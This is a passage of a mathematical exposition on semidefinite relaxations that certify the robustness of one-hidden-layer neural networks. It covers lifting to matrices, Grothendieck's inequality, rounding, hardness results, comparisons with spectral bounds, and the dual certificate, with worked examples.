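The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and for symmetric matrices $\mathrm{trace}(MP) = \sum_{ij} M_{ij} P_{ij}$. We write $P$ for $yy^\top$ and call it the lifted matrix. The objective is linear in the entries of $P$.

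So far this only changes the notation. A matrix has the form $yy^\top$ exactly when it is positive semidefinite and has rank at most one. As in the three-sign problem, the rank condition spoils convexity. Dropping it and keeping $P \succeq 0$ gives the gradient relaxation, the semidefinite program of January 2018:

$$f(\tilde x) \;\le\; f(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{4}\, \max_P \big\{ \mathrm{trace}(MP) \;:\; P \succeq 0,\;\; P_{jj} \le 1 \text{ for every } j \big\}.$$

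The bound remains valid because every permitted $y$ still has its matrix $yy^\top$ in the larger set, with the same objective value.

The first entry of $y$ is the constant 1, but the program cannot fix its sign because $y$ and $-y$ have the same matrix $yy^\top$. Wang and colleagues prove that this does not matter by replacing the constant with a variable $\tau$ that may be $1$ or $-1$. If the best solution has $\tau = -1$, flipping the sign of every variable gives a solution with $\tau = 1$ and the same products.

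The lifted problem is far larger than the original. The digit network that Raghunathan and colleagues trained has 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, so $y$ has 1,285 entries and $P$ has 826,255 distinct entries. The objective involves at most 392,784 of these, the products of each $t_i$ with the constant and with each $s_j$. The other entries, such as the product of two slopes, affect the answer only through the condition $P \succeq 0$, which constrains all entries jointly.

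The same method, called Shor's relaxation, works for any quadratic objective with quadratic constraints. In *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020), Latorre, Rolland and Cevher applied it to the gradient norm of a network and noted that for one hidden layer it gives exactly the program of Raghunathan and colleagues.

### The diagonal constraints

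The condition $-1 \le y_j \le 1$ is the same as $y_j^2 \le 1$, and $y_j^2$ is the $j$-th diagonal entry of $yy^\top$, so the condition becomes $P_{jj} \le 1$ in the lifted problem. The program limits the slopes and signs only through these diagonal constraints.

Without these constraints the maximum would be infinite. In the two-unit example, with $y = (1, 1, 0, 1, 1)$ again, the matrix $P = c\, yy^\top$ is positive semidefinite for every $c > 0$ and has objective value $2c$. The same construction works for any nonzero $M$ if $y$ is replaced by an eigenvector of $M$ with a positive eigenvalue.

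Limiting the diagonal also limits all the other entries. If we write $P_{ij} = p_i \cdot p_j$ as before, $P_{jj}$ is the squared length of $p_j$. So if every diagonal entry is at most 1, no vector is longer than 1, and every inner product is between $-1$ and $1$.

Raghunathan and colleagues require the diagonal entries to satisfy $P_{jj} \le 1$, although they write that $(yy^\top)_{jj} = 1$ for every valid $y$, which is true only if every entry of $y$ is $1$ or $-1$. Wang and colleagues require $P_{jj} = 1$. The two programs have the same optimal value. Raising any $P_{jj}$ below 1 to 1 adds a diagonal matrix with no negative entries, so $P$ stays positive semidefinite, and the objective doesn't change because $M_{jj} = 0$.

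Before lifting, too, requiring $y_j^2 = 1$ changes nothing, because the quadratic expression has a maximum at a corner.

Both facts depend on the zero diagonal of $M$. By contrast, the maximum of $-y^2$ for $y$ between $-1$ and $1$ is 0, at $y = 0$, but requiring $y^2 = 1$ instead of $y^2 \le 1$ would give $-1$. For an objective with such terms, only the inequality gives a valid upper bound.

### The two-unit example with unit vectors

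With ones on the diagonal, $P$ is a table of inner products of unit vectors. The two-unit example needs five of them: $p_0$ for the constant, $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the signs $t_1$ and $t_2$, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the rescaled slopes $s_1$ and $s_2$. The program maximizes

$$\tfrac12\big[\, 2\, p_0 \cdot p_1 + p_1 \cdot (q_1 + q_2) + p_2 \cdot (q_1 - q_2) \,\big].$$

The vector $p_0$ occurs only in the first term, which is largest when $p_0 = p_1$ and then equals 2. The second term is largest when $p_1$ points along $q_1 + q_2$, and the third when $p_2$ points along $q_1 - q_2$. The objective is then

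$$\tfrac12\big[\, 2 + \|q_1 + q_2\| + \|q_1 - q_2\| \,\big].$$

The two lengths cannot both be large, because

$$\|q_1 + q_2\|^2 + \|q_1 - q_2\|^2 = 2\|q_1\|^2 + 2\|q_2\|^2 = 4.$$

Two nonnegative numbers whose squares add up to 4 have a sum of at most $2\sqrt2$, which they reach when both equal $\sqrt2$. This happens when $q_1$ and $q_2$ are perpendicular. The maximum is $\tfrac12(2 + 2\sqrt2) = 1 + \sqrt2$, so the gradient relaxation gives the bound

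$$(1 + \sqrt2)\,\epsilon \approx 2.414\,\epsilon.$$

The optimal vectors all lie in a plane. If $q_2$ points at 0 degrees, then $p_1$ and $p_0$ point at 45, $q_1$ at 90 and $p_2$ at 135. The table lists the five products in the objective for the best choice of signs and for these vectors. For the last column, we drop the constraint $P \succeq 0$ and set each entry separately to whichever of $1$ and $-1$ is better.

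| Product | Coefficient | Best signs | Best unit vectors | Entries set separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 \cdot t_1$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $t_1 s_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 1 |
| $t_1 s_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 1 |
| $t_2 s_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 1 |
| $t_2 s_2$ | $-1$ | 1 | $-0.707$ | $-1$ |
| Half the weighted sum | | 2 | 2.414 | 3 |

No choice of signs achieves the last column. The product of the four terms $t_1 s_1$, $t_1 s_2$, $t_2 s_1$ and $-t_2 s_2$ is $-(t_1 t_2 s_1 s_2)^2 = -1$, so at least one of them is $-1$ and their sum is at most 2. With unit vectors in place of signs, each term can equal 0.707, which gives a sum of 2.83. Requiring $P \succeq 0$ still removes more than half of the excess over 2 that comes from setting each entry separately.

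The first row of the optimal $P$ contains the products of the variables with the constant. Reading the variables from this row gives $t = (1, 0)$ and $s = (0.707, 0.707)$, so each unit has a slope of about 0.854. With these values, the quadratic expression is only 1.707. No vector $y$ could produce this matrix, because its entry for the product $t_2 s_1$ is 0.707 while its entry for $t_2$ is 0.

In the example, the bound of $2.414\epsilon$ is 21% above the true maximum, but tighter than the $3\epsilon$ from Wong and Kolter's linear program and the $4\epsilon$ from interval arithmetic. Wang and colleagues prove that for any network, the lifting adds less than 79% to the maximum of the quadratic expression. A tighter bound can decide whether an input is certified. For the shifted margin $f(x) - 3\epsilon$, interval arithmetic is too loose to prove safety, and so is the linear program, which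 gives 0. The gradient relaxation proves it with a bound of about $-0.586\epsilon$. If the shift were $2.2\epsilon$, the input would still be safe, but the gradient relaxation would give $+0.214\epsilon$ and also fail to prove it.

### Narrower slope ranges

Often we know more about a slope than that it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the slope of unit $j$ lies between $a_j$ and $b_j$. We can write it as

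$$\tfrac12(a_j + b_j) + \tfrac12(b_j - a_j)\, s_j, \qquad -1 \le s_j \le 1,$$

and leave the constraint $P_{jj} \le 1$ as it is. Only $M$ changes. The linear block $W^\top v$ becomes $W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)(a + b)$, and the block $W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)$ becomes $W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\,\mathrm{diag}(b - a)$. For the sigmoid, with $a_j = 0$ and $b_j = \tfrac14$, every entry of $M$ shrinks to a quarter.

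The input box can give a narrower range of slopes. Latorre and colleagues point out that bounding each hidden sum over the box with interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as one run of the network. The slope of a ReLU never decreases as its sum grows, so $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the slopes at the lower and upper ends of the interval. The sigmoid's slope peaks at zero and falls on either side. If the sum runs from 1 to 2, $b_j$ is about 0.197 and $a_j$ is about 0.105, the slopes at the two ends. If the interval contains zero, $b_j$ is $\tfrac14$ and $a_j$ is the smaller of the two end slopes.

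An interval may also end exactly at the kink of a ReLU. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, defines the slope range by the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its sum, which is the ratio used in the derivative-free proof of the quadratic bound. For a ReLU whose sum runs from 0 to $4\epsilon$, this ratio is always 1, so we can set $a_j = b_j = 1$.

If $a_j = b_j$, the objective does not depend on $s_j$. A unit that is off throughout the box contributes nothing to $M$, and one that is always active contributes only to the linear term. Latorre and colleagues write the rescaling in the opposite direction, dividing by $b_j - a_j$, so their formula needs an exception for units with $a_j = b_j$.

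The next table applies this to the two-unit network at four inputs.

| Input | Slope of unit 1 | Slope of unit 2 | True rise | Gradient relaxation with these ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-2\epsilon, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(2\epsilon, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | $2\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ |
| $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ | 1 | 0 to 1 | $2\epsilon$ | $2.309\epsilon$ |
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | $2\epsilon$ | $2.414\epsilon$ |

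If both slopes had their full range, the bound on the rise would be $2.414\epsilon$ at all four. At $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ the objective is $\tfrac12[3t_1 + t_2 + s_2(t_1 - t_2)]$. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between $p_1$ and $p_2$. For a given $c$, the best choice of the other vectors gives $\tfrac12\big[\sqrt{10 + 6c} + \sqrt{2 - 2c}\,\big]$, which has a maximum of $4/\sqrt3 \approx 2.309$ at $c = \tfrac13$.

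A variable can also stay in its original units, with its range written into the constraint. Chen and colleagues write $l \le z \le u$ as $(z - l)(z - u) \le 0$, which limits the diagonal entry for $z^2$ to at most $(l + u)z - lu$. The ReLU relaxation of November 2018 uses constraints of this kind.

Latorre and colleagues tested the effect of narrower ranges on random networks, although they used linear programs instead of semidefinite ones. Averaged over 15 networks, the bounds for a small box were clearly lower than the bound for the whole input space. However, narrower ranges make $M$ depend on the input and on $\epsilon$, so the same 45 programs can no longer be used for every image. Certifying 10,000 test images against nine wrong classes each would take 90,000 programs. Raghunathan and colleagues needed ten minutes for one program, and at that rate, running all 90,000 one after another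 would take about 20 months.

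## How much is lost by replacing the products with a matrix

Replacing the products with a matrix causes a further loss, beyond those from the steepest gradient and the free slopes. We measure it separately by dividing the optimal value of the semidefinite program by $L$, the maximum of the quadratic expression. In the two-unit example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at the origin, this ratio is $2.414/2 \approx 1.207$.

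If a network has only one input, the ratio is 1. Every product in the objective then involves the same unit vector $p_1$, so the objective is largest when each of the other vectors points in the same direction as $p_1$ or the opposite direction, and signs can achieve the same value. The gradient relaxation therefore matches the quadratic bound on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ and the other one-input networks, and the looseness on these networks comes entirely from the earlier steps.

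### The quadratic maximum as a matrix norm

With the rescaled slopes, $L$ is the maximum of $\tfrac12\, t^\top\big(W^\top v + W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s\big)$. We can put the linear coefficients and the quadratic ones side by side in one matrix with $d$ rows and $m + 1$ columns:

$$A = \big[\, W^\top v,\;\; W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v) \,\big].$$

The infinity-to-one norm of $A$ is the largest $\ell_1$ norm that $A$ can produce from a vector with entries between $-1$ and $1$:

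$$\|A\|_{\infty \to 1} = \max_{\sigma \in [-1,1]^{m+1}} \|A\sigma\|_1 = \max_{t,\,\sigma} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, t_i\, \sigma_j .$$

Some vector of signs reaches this maximum. If its first entry is $1$, the other entries are the rescaled slopes $s$, and the sum is twice the objective. If its first entry is $-1$, we can flip every sign, as before. Hence

$$L = \tfrac12 \|A\|_{\infty \to 1}.$$

In the two-unit example,

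$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It maps $(1, 1, 1)$ to $(4, 0)$ and $(1, 1, -1)$ to $(2, 2)$. Both results have an $\ell_1$ norm of 4, and no other choice of signs gives a larger one. Half of this norm is 2, the known maximum.

The semidefinite program maximizes the same sum with unit vectors in place of signs. Let $p_i$, $q_j$ and $q_0$ (previously $p_0$) be the vectors that replace $t_i$, $s_j$ and the constant. The program's optimal value is $\tfrac12 \mathrm{SDP}(A)$, where $\mathrm{SDP}(A)$ is the maximum of $\sum_{ij} A_{ij}\, p_i \cdot q_j$. The halves cancel, so the loss from this step is $\mathrm{SDP}(A) / \|A\|_{\infty\to1}$.

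### Grothendieck's inequality

In the 1950s the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck proved that this ratio has a ceiling that depends on neither the matrix nor its size. There is a constant $K$ such that, for every real matrix $A$,

$$\max_{\|p_i\| = \|q_j\| = 1}\; \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\; p_i \cdot q_j \;\le\; K \max_{t_i,\, \sigma_j = \pm 1}\; \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, t_i\, \sigma_j .$$

The smallest such constant is Grothendieck's constant, $K_G$. Nobody knows its exact value, but Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, proved that it lies between 1.773 and 1.7799. Wang and colleagues applied the inequality to networks, using the older bound of 1.783. It gives

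$$L \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\mathrm{SDP}(A) \;\le\; K_G\, L,$$

so the matrix step adds less than 78% to the quadratic maximum, however many inputs and hidden units the network has. They note that Raghunathan and colleagues had treated the relaxation as a heuristic.

For networks with two inputs, a short calculation gives a lower ceiling of $\sqrt2$. Let $c = p_1 \cdot p_2$, and let $(a, b)$ be a column of $A$. The best $q_j$ for this column points along $a p_1 + b p_2$ and contributes the length of that vector, which is

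$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2abc} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1+c}{2}}\;|a + b| + \sqrt{\tfrac{1-c}{2}}\;|a - b| .$$

Squaring the right side gives the expression under the left root plus a term that is never negative. Summed over all columns, the $|a+b|$ terms give the value at the signs $t = (1, 1)$ and the $|a-b|$ terms give the value at $t = (1, -1)$, so neither sum exceeds $\|A\|_{\infty\to1}$. The two square roots are the cosine and sine of a single angle, so they add up to at most $\sqrt2$.

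A network with four hidden units reaches this ceiling:

$$f(x) = |x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 - x_2|,$$

where each absolute value $|z|$ is a pair of units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. The function equals $2\max(|x_1|, |x_2|)$, so its true maximum over the box around the origin is $2\epsilon$. The quadratic bound is also $2\epsilon$, but the gradient relaxation gives $2\sqrt2\,\epsilon \approx 2.828\,\epsilon$. The two-unit example has a lower ratio because its linear term adds the same amount to both maxima. Pairing the units makes the linear coefficients cancel.

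The same pairing turns any matrix $B$ with columns $b_j$ into a network, $f(x) = \sum_j |b_j^\top x|$, for which $L = \|B\|_{\infty\to1}$ and the semidefinite value is $\mathrm{SDP}(B)$. Networks can therefore come as close to $K_G$ as matrices can, and the lower bound of 1.773 means that the semidefinite value exceeds $L$ by more than 77% for some network. The quadratic bound for such a network is exact at the origin, so all of the overshoot comes from replacing the products with a matrix.

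Because of this ceiling, dividing by the semidefinite value instead of $L$ preserves at least 56% of the certified radius, $-f(x)/L$. In the two-unit example with a bias that lowers the margin at the origin to $-3$, the quadratic bound certifies every $\epsilon$ below 1.5, and the gradient relaxation certifies every $\epsilon$ below about 1.24.

However, the certificate can exceed the true worst case by more than a factor of $K_G$. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the bound is twice the true rise, and 2 is greater than $K_G$, even though replacing the products with a matrix adds no error there. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, the true rise is 0 and the bound is 1, so the bound is not within any finite factor of the true rise.

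### From unit vectors back to signs

The usual proof of Grothendieck's inequality converts the optimal unit vectors into signs and shows that the signs still achieve at least a fixed fraction of the semidefinite value. Goemans and Williamson did this for MAXCUT by choosing a random hyperplane through the origin and assigning $+1$ to vectors on one side and $-1$ to those on the other.

Suppose the angle between $p_i$ and $q_j$ is $\theta$. The hyperplane separates them with probability $\theta/\pi$, so the average product of their signs is

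$$1 - \frac{2\theta}{\pi} = \frac{2}{\pi} \arcsin(p_i \cdot q_j).$$

An inner product of $1$ or $-1$ is unchanged, while one near zero shrinks by about 36%. Despite this uneven shrinkage, the relaxation for MAXCUT with nonnegative edge weights exceeds the true maximum by at most about 14%. A network's coefficients have both signs, however. If a few large negative terms partly offset many small positive ones, the positive terms shrink more, and the total can lose far more than 36% or even become negative. The 21% loss in the two-unit example shows that the MAXCUT guarantee does not carry over to networks.

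In the 1970s Jean-Louis Krivine found a correction that makes all the terms shrink equally. Before drawing the hyperplane, he replaced the vectors with new unit vectors $p_i'$ and $q_j'$ such that

$$p_i' \cdot q_j' = \sin(c\; p_i \cdot q_j)$$

for a constant $c$. The arcsine then undoes the sine, and the average product of the signs is exactly $\tfrac{2c}{\pi}\, p_i \cdot q_j$ for every pair.

To construct the new vectors, expand the sine as a power series:

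$$\sin(cz) = cz - \frac{c^3 z^3}{3!} + \frac{c^5 z^5}{5!} - \cdots$$

If $z = p \cdot q$, then $z^3$ is the inner product of two vectors, one listing all products of three entries of $p$ and the other listing the corresponding products for $q$. The same construction works for every power, so we can stack the vectors for $k = 1, 3, 5, \dots$, scaled by $\sqrt{c^k/k!}$, and put the minus signs of the series on the $q$ side only. We can treat the two sides differently because the objective never multiplies one $p_i$ by another or one $q_j$ by another.

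The squared length of each new vector is $c + c^3/3! + c^5/5! + \cdots = \sinh c$. It must equal 1, so $c = \ln(1 + \sqrt2) \approx 0.881$. The random signs then achieve $\tfrac{2c}{\pi}\,\mathrm{SDP}(A)$ on average. At least one draw does as well as the average, and no draw can exceed $\|A\|_{\infty\to1}$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{SDP}(A) \;\le\; \frac{\pi}{2\ln(1+\sqrt2)}\, \|A\|_{\infty\to1} \approx 1.7822\, \|A\|_{\infty\to1}.$$

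Grothendieck's original proof gave an upper bound of 2.3013, according to *An Upper Bound on Grothendieck's Constant* (2026). Krivine conjectured that his own bound was exact, but Braverman, Makarychev, Makarychev and Naor disproved this in 2011 by mixing the hyperplane with another way of dividing space. They did not show how much lower $K_G$ is. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave an explicit gap in *The Grothendieck Constant is Less Than $\frac{\pi}{2\log(1+\sqrt{2})}-10^{-5}$*.

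The improvement in the upper bound on the Grothendieck constant from 1.7822 to 1.7799 hardly matters for a network's certificate. *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised the lower bound, which had stood at 1.6769 for decades, to $6\pi/11 \approx 1.7135$ with the help of an AI research system. Heilman and colleagues then raised it to 1.773, which is so close to the upper bound that little room remains for a better general guarantee.

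Rounding can also show how much the matrix step has lost on a particular network, because any signs it produces give a lower bound on $L$ to compare with the semidefinite value. In the two-unit example, plain hyperplane rounding finds the maximum of 2 with probability 1. Krivine's version averages only 1.355 because it shrinks every term to 56%. Its advantage is that this percentage is the same for every matrix.

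### Why a better guarantee is out of reach

Wang and colleagues prove that computing $L$ is MAXSNP-hard, which makes $L$ hard to approximate arbitrarily closely. Their proof starts from the cut norm of a matrix $B$. Any choice of rows and columns picks out the entries where they cross, and the cut norm is the largest absolute value that the sum of these entries can have. Alon and Naor had already shown that computing the cut norm is MAXSNP-hard.

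To turn the cut norm into a network problem, add one more row to $B$ that contains the column sums. Then build a network with one input per row, one hidden unit per column and output weights of 1. The active units select a set of columns, and the entries of the gradient are the row totals $r_i$ over those columns, followed by the sum of all the $r_i$. Its $\ell_1$ norm is

$$\sum_i |r_i| + \Big|\sum_i r_i\Big| = 2\max(R_+, R_-),$$

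where $R_+$ is the sum of the positive $r_i$ and $R_-$ is the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. Selecting the rows with positive totals gives a block that adds up to $R_+$, and selecting those with negative totals gives one that adds up to $-R_-$. The network's $L$ is therefore exactly twice the cut norm, and an algorithm for one would solve the other.

This argument rules out some approximation factor, but it doesn't show that $K_G$ is the best possible. Raghavendra and Steurer proved in 2009 that approximating the infinity-to-one norm within any constant below $K_G$ is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture holds.

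A unique game is a set of constraints on pairs of variables, where fixing either variable in a pair leaves only one permitted value for the other. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where almost all constraints can hold at once from games where hardly any can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) summarizes the conjecture as the claim that satisfying many constraints can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation would be acceptable.

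The conjecture was still open when Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof found by its AI, with a certificate for the proof checker Lean. Raghavendra and Steurer's result therefore no longer depends on a conjecture, and approximating the norm within any constant below $K_G$ is NP-hard. Pairing hidden units turns any matrix into a network whose $L$ is the norm of that matrix, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller factor than the gradient relaxation for every one-hidden-layer network.

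The hardness applies to guarantees that cover all networks. On a given network, a larger relaxation can still give a lower bound.

### Two cheaper bounds

Raghunathan and colleagues compare their relaxation with two bounds that need no semidefinite program. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the hidden units' outputs move no further, in Euclidean length, than the sums inside them. For a displacement $\delta$ within the box, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

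$$f(x + \delta) - f(x) \;\le\; \|v\|_2\, \|W\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \|v\|_2\, \|W\|_2\, \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon \sqrt{d}\; \|W\|_2\, \|v\|_2 .$$

Here $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The result is the spectral bound. Replacing $\|W\|_2$ with the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, gives the Frobenius bound. The Frobenius bound is never lower than the spectral bound, but the Frobenius norm is easier to penalize during training, and penalizing it amounts to ordinary weight decay.

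In the two-unit example, the rows of $W$ are perpendicular and have length $\sqrt2$, so $W$ stretches every vector by a factor of $\sqrt2$. With $\|v\|_2 = \sqrt2$ and $d = 2$, the spectral bound is $2\sqrt2\,\epsilon \approx 2.83\,\epsilon$. Replacing the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm, which is 2, gives $4\epsilon$, no better than interval arithmetic. The gradient relaxation gives $2.414\,\epsilon$.

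The gradient relaxation never exceeds the spectral bound on any network. To see this, let $r_j = \tfrac12(q_0 + q_j)$, a vector of length at most 1. The semidefinite objective is then

$$\sum_j v_j\; r_j \cdot \Big(\sum_i W_{ji}\, p_i\Big) \;\le\; \|v\|_2 \Big(\sum_j \Big\|\sum_i W_{ji}\, p_i\Big\|^2\Big)^{1/2} \;\le\; \|v\|_2\, \|W\|_2 \sqrt{d} .$$

The last step holds because $W$ acts separately on each coordinate of the vectors $p_i$, and the squared lengths of these $d$ unit vectors add up to $d$.

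No constant like $K_G$ limits how loose the spectral bound can be. The spectral bound replaces the box with the Euclidean ball around it. For an image of 784 pixels, this ball allows one pixel to change by $28\epsilon$. If a network depends on only one pixel, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, its spectral bound is $28\epsilon$, while the quadratic bound and the gradient relaxation both give $\epsilon$.

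### Measured losses on digit classifiers

To compare the bounds, Wang and colleagues trained one-hidden-layer classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten-digit images. Each classified more than 92% of the test images correctly. The table shows the results for the score of one class. The sampled column gives the largest gradient norm found at 200,000 random inputs, which is a lower bound on $L$. The next three columns give upper bounds. LiPopt is the linear-programming tool of Latorre and colleagues, and the last column is a product of norms of the weight matrices.

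| Hidden units | Exact $L$ | Sampled | Semidefinite | LiPopt | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 134.76 | 134.76 | 142.19 | 180.38 | 411.90 |
| 16 | 175.24 | 175.24 | 185.18 | 259.44 | 578.54 |
| 64 | – | 253.89 | 287.60 | 510.00 | 1207.70 |
| 128 | – | 266.22 | 346.27 | 780.46 | 2004.34 |
| 256 | – | 306.98 | 425.04 | 1011.65 | 2697.38 |

The loss from replacing the products with a matrix, isolated using exact values, is 5.5% for 8 hidden units and 5.7% for 16. Both are far below the 78% that Grothendieck's inequality allows.

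On the wider networks, the semidefinite value exceeds the sampled one by 13%, 30% and 38%. Part of that growth may come from the sampling. A network with 16 units has 65,536 slope patterns, fewer than the number of sampled inputs, but one with 64 units has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, and random inputs may miss the steepest. Wang and colleagues cite the fact that all of these ratios stay below 1.783 as support for their theorem, but this is weak support because a poor sample could push the ratio above 1.783 without contradicting the theorem. The ratios are more useful as upper limits on the loss. With 256 units, $K_G$ alone implies only that $L$ is at least 239, while sampling raises that lower bound to 306.98.

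LiPopt's bound is 27% above the semidefinite value for 8 hidden units and 138% above it for 256. Higher-degree polynomials would in principle tighten the bound, but Wang and colleagues used degree 2 because they projected that a single value at degree 3 would take at least 200 hours even with 8 hidden units. They attribute LiPopt's disadvantage to its generality, since it treats $L$ as an arbitrary polynomial problem over a cube, a class that includes problems with no constant-factor approximation unless P = NP.

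The semidefinite program was also faster than LiPopt, taking 71 seconds for 256 units, compared with 2,690 seconds for LiPopt. For 16 units, the semidefinite program took 22 seconds, longer than the exact search.

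## The dual form: a bound from any choice of multipliers

Any matrix $P$ that satisfies the constraints of the gradient relaxation gives a value no higher than the program's maximum. A solver that improves $P$ step by step and stops early may therefore return a number too low to be a certificate. The dual form avoids this problem. It minimizes over one number per diagonal constraint, and every choice of these numbers gives a valid upper bound. Raghunathan and colleagues used the dual to compute certificates and to train networks against them.

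### From a maximum over matrices to a minimum over multipliers

The matrix $P$ has $D = d + m + 1$ rows and no diagonal entry above 1, so $\mathrm{trace}(P) \le D$. We first add this inequality as an explicit constraint. It is redundant now, but it will matter once we remove the limits on the individual entries.

Next, we give each constraint $P_{jj} \le 1$ a multiplier $c_j \ge 0$ and move it into the objective:

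$$\mathrm{trace}(MP) + \sum_j c_j\,(1 - P_{jj}).$$

If $P$ satisfies the constraints, none of the added terms is negative, and the smallest total they can have is 0, at $c = 0$. If some $P_{jj}$ exceeds 1, a large $c_j$ makes the expression as low as we like. The original maximum is therefore

$$\max_{P \succeq 0,\; \mathrm{trace}(P) \le D}\;\; \min_{c \ge 0}\;\; \mathrm{trace}(MP) + \sum_j c_j\,(1 - P_{jj}).$$

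We now swap the maximum and the minimum, which leaves the value unchanged. A swap in this direction can never lower the value, and here a minimax theorem rules out an increase because the expression is linear in $P$ and in $c$ and the trace limit keeps the set of matrices bounded.

For a fixed $c$, the terms that contain $P$ combine into $\mathrm{trace}(BP)$ with $B = M - \mathrm{diag}(c)$. Any positive semidefinite $P$ is a sum of matrices $uu^\top$, and the squared lengths of the vectors $u$ add up to the trace of $P$. Each vector contributes $u^\top B u$, which is at most $\lambda_{\max}(B)\,\|u\|^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}(B)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $B$. The best $P$ thus spends the whole trace on the top eigenvector and achieves $D\,\lambda_{\max}(B)$. If $\lambda_{\max}(B)$ is negative, $P = 0$ is better and gives 0. Writing $\lambda_{\max}^+$ for the larger of $\lambda_{\max}$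 and 0, we get

$$\max_{P \succeq 0,\; P_{jj} \le 1} \mathrm{trace}(MP) \;=\; \min_{c \in \mathbb{R}^D}\; D\,\lambda_{\max}^+\big(M - \mathrm{diag}(c)\big) + \sum_j \max(c_j, 0).$$

The last term uses $\max(c_j, 0)$ instead of $c_j$ so that $c$ needs no constraint. Raising a negative $c_j$ to zero leaves the sum unchanged and cannot increase the eigenvalue, so negative multipliers never tighten the bound.

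The minimax theorem is necessary only for the equality. That every $c$ gives an upper bound follows from one line. For $c \ge 0$ and any permitted $P$,

$$\mathrm{trace}(MP) = \mathrm{trace}\big((M - \mathrm{diag}(c))P\big) + \sum_j c_j P_{jj} \;\le\; D\,\lambda_{\max}^+\big(M - \mathrm{diag}(c)\big) + \sum_j c_j .$$

Multiplying the right side by $\epsilon/4$ and adding $f(x)$ gives a certificate for any choice of $c$. An optimizer can therefore stop early and still certify inputs, though perhaps fewer of them. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) uses the same property, called weak duality, for a different relaxation.

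Without the trace limit, the maximum over $P$ would be infinite unless $\mathrm{diag}(c) - M$ were positive semidefinite, and a gradient method would keep stepping outside the set of multipliers that satisfy this condition. With the limit, if the largest eigenvalue of $M - \mathrm{diag}(c)$ is $\mu > 0$, the violation adds $D\mu$ to the bound. Repairing the violation by adding $\mu$ to each of the $D$ multipliers would instead add the same amount.

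### A certificate to check by hand

In the two-unit example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at the origin, $D = 5$. In the order $(1, t_1, t_2, s_1, s_2)$, the best multipliers are

$$c = \big(2,\;\; 2 + \sqrt2,\;\; \sqrt2,\;\; \sqrt2,\;\; \sqrt2\big), \qquad \sum_j c_j = 4 + 4\sqrt2 .$$

To see that $\mathrm{diag}(c) - M$ is positive semidefinite, take any vector $y = (y_0, t_1, t_2, s_1, s_2)$ and complete the squares:

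$$\sum_j c_j y_j^2 - y^\top M y = 2\,(y_0 - t_1)^2 + \sqrt2\,\Big(t_1 - \tfrac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2 + \sqrt2\,\Big(t_2 - \tfrac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2 .$$

The right side is never negative, so $y^\top M y \le \sum_j c_j = 4 + 4\sqrt2$ whenever every entry of $y$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. Multiplying by $\epsilon/4$ gives $(1 + \sqrt2)\,\epsilon$. A reader can check this certificate by multiplying out three squares, without running a solver or knowing how $c$ was found.

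No other $c$ gives a smaller bound, because the unit vectors that solve the primal program achieve $(1+\sqrt2)\,\epsilon$. These vectors also make all three squares zero, because they satisfy $p_0 = p_1$, $p_1 = (q_1 + q_2)/\sqrt2$ and $p_2 = (q_1 - q_2)/\sqrt2$.

Worse multipliers still work:

| Multipliers $c$ | Sum | $\lambda_{\max}^+(M - \mathrm{diag}(c))$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ | 0 | 2.449 | $3.062\,\epsilon$ |
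| $(2, 3, 1, 1, 1)$ | 8 | 0.414 | $2.518\,\epsilon$ |
| $(2, 3.41, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41)$ | 9.64 | 0.0042 | $2.4153\,\epsilon$ |
| exact optimum | 9.657 | 0 | $2.4142\,\epsilon$ |

Whole-number multipliers are enough to give a tighter bound than the $3\epsilon$ of Wong and Kolter's linear program. In the third row, the sum alone would give $2.41\,\epsilon$, which is unproven because it is below the relaxation's optimal value, and the eigenvalue term corrects for the rounding.

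Wang, Jha and Dvijotham (2023), in *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification*, derived a variant for programs that require $P_{jj} = 1$. In terms of $c$, it is

$$\min_c\; D\,\lambda_{\max}\big(M - \mathrm{diag}(c)\big) + \sum_j c_j,$$

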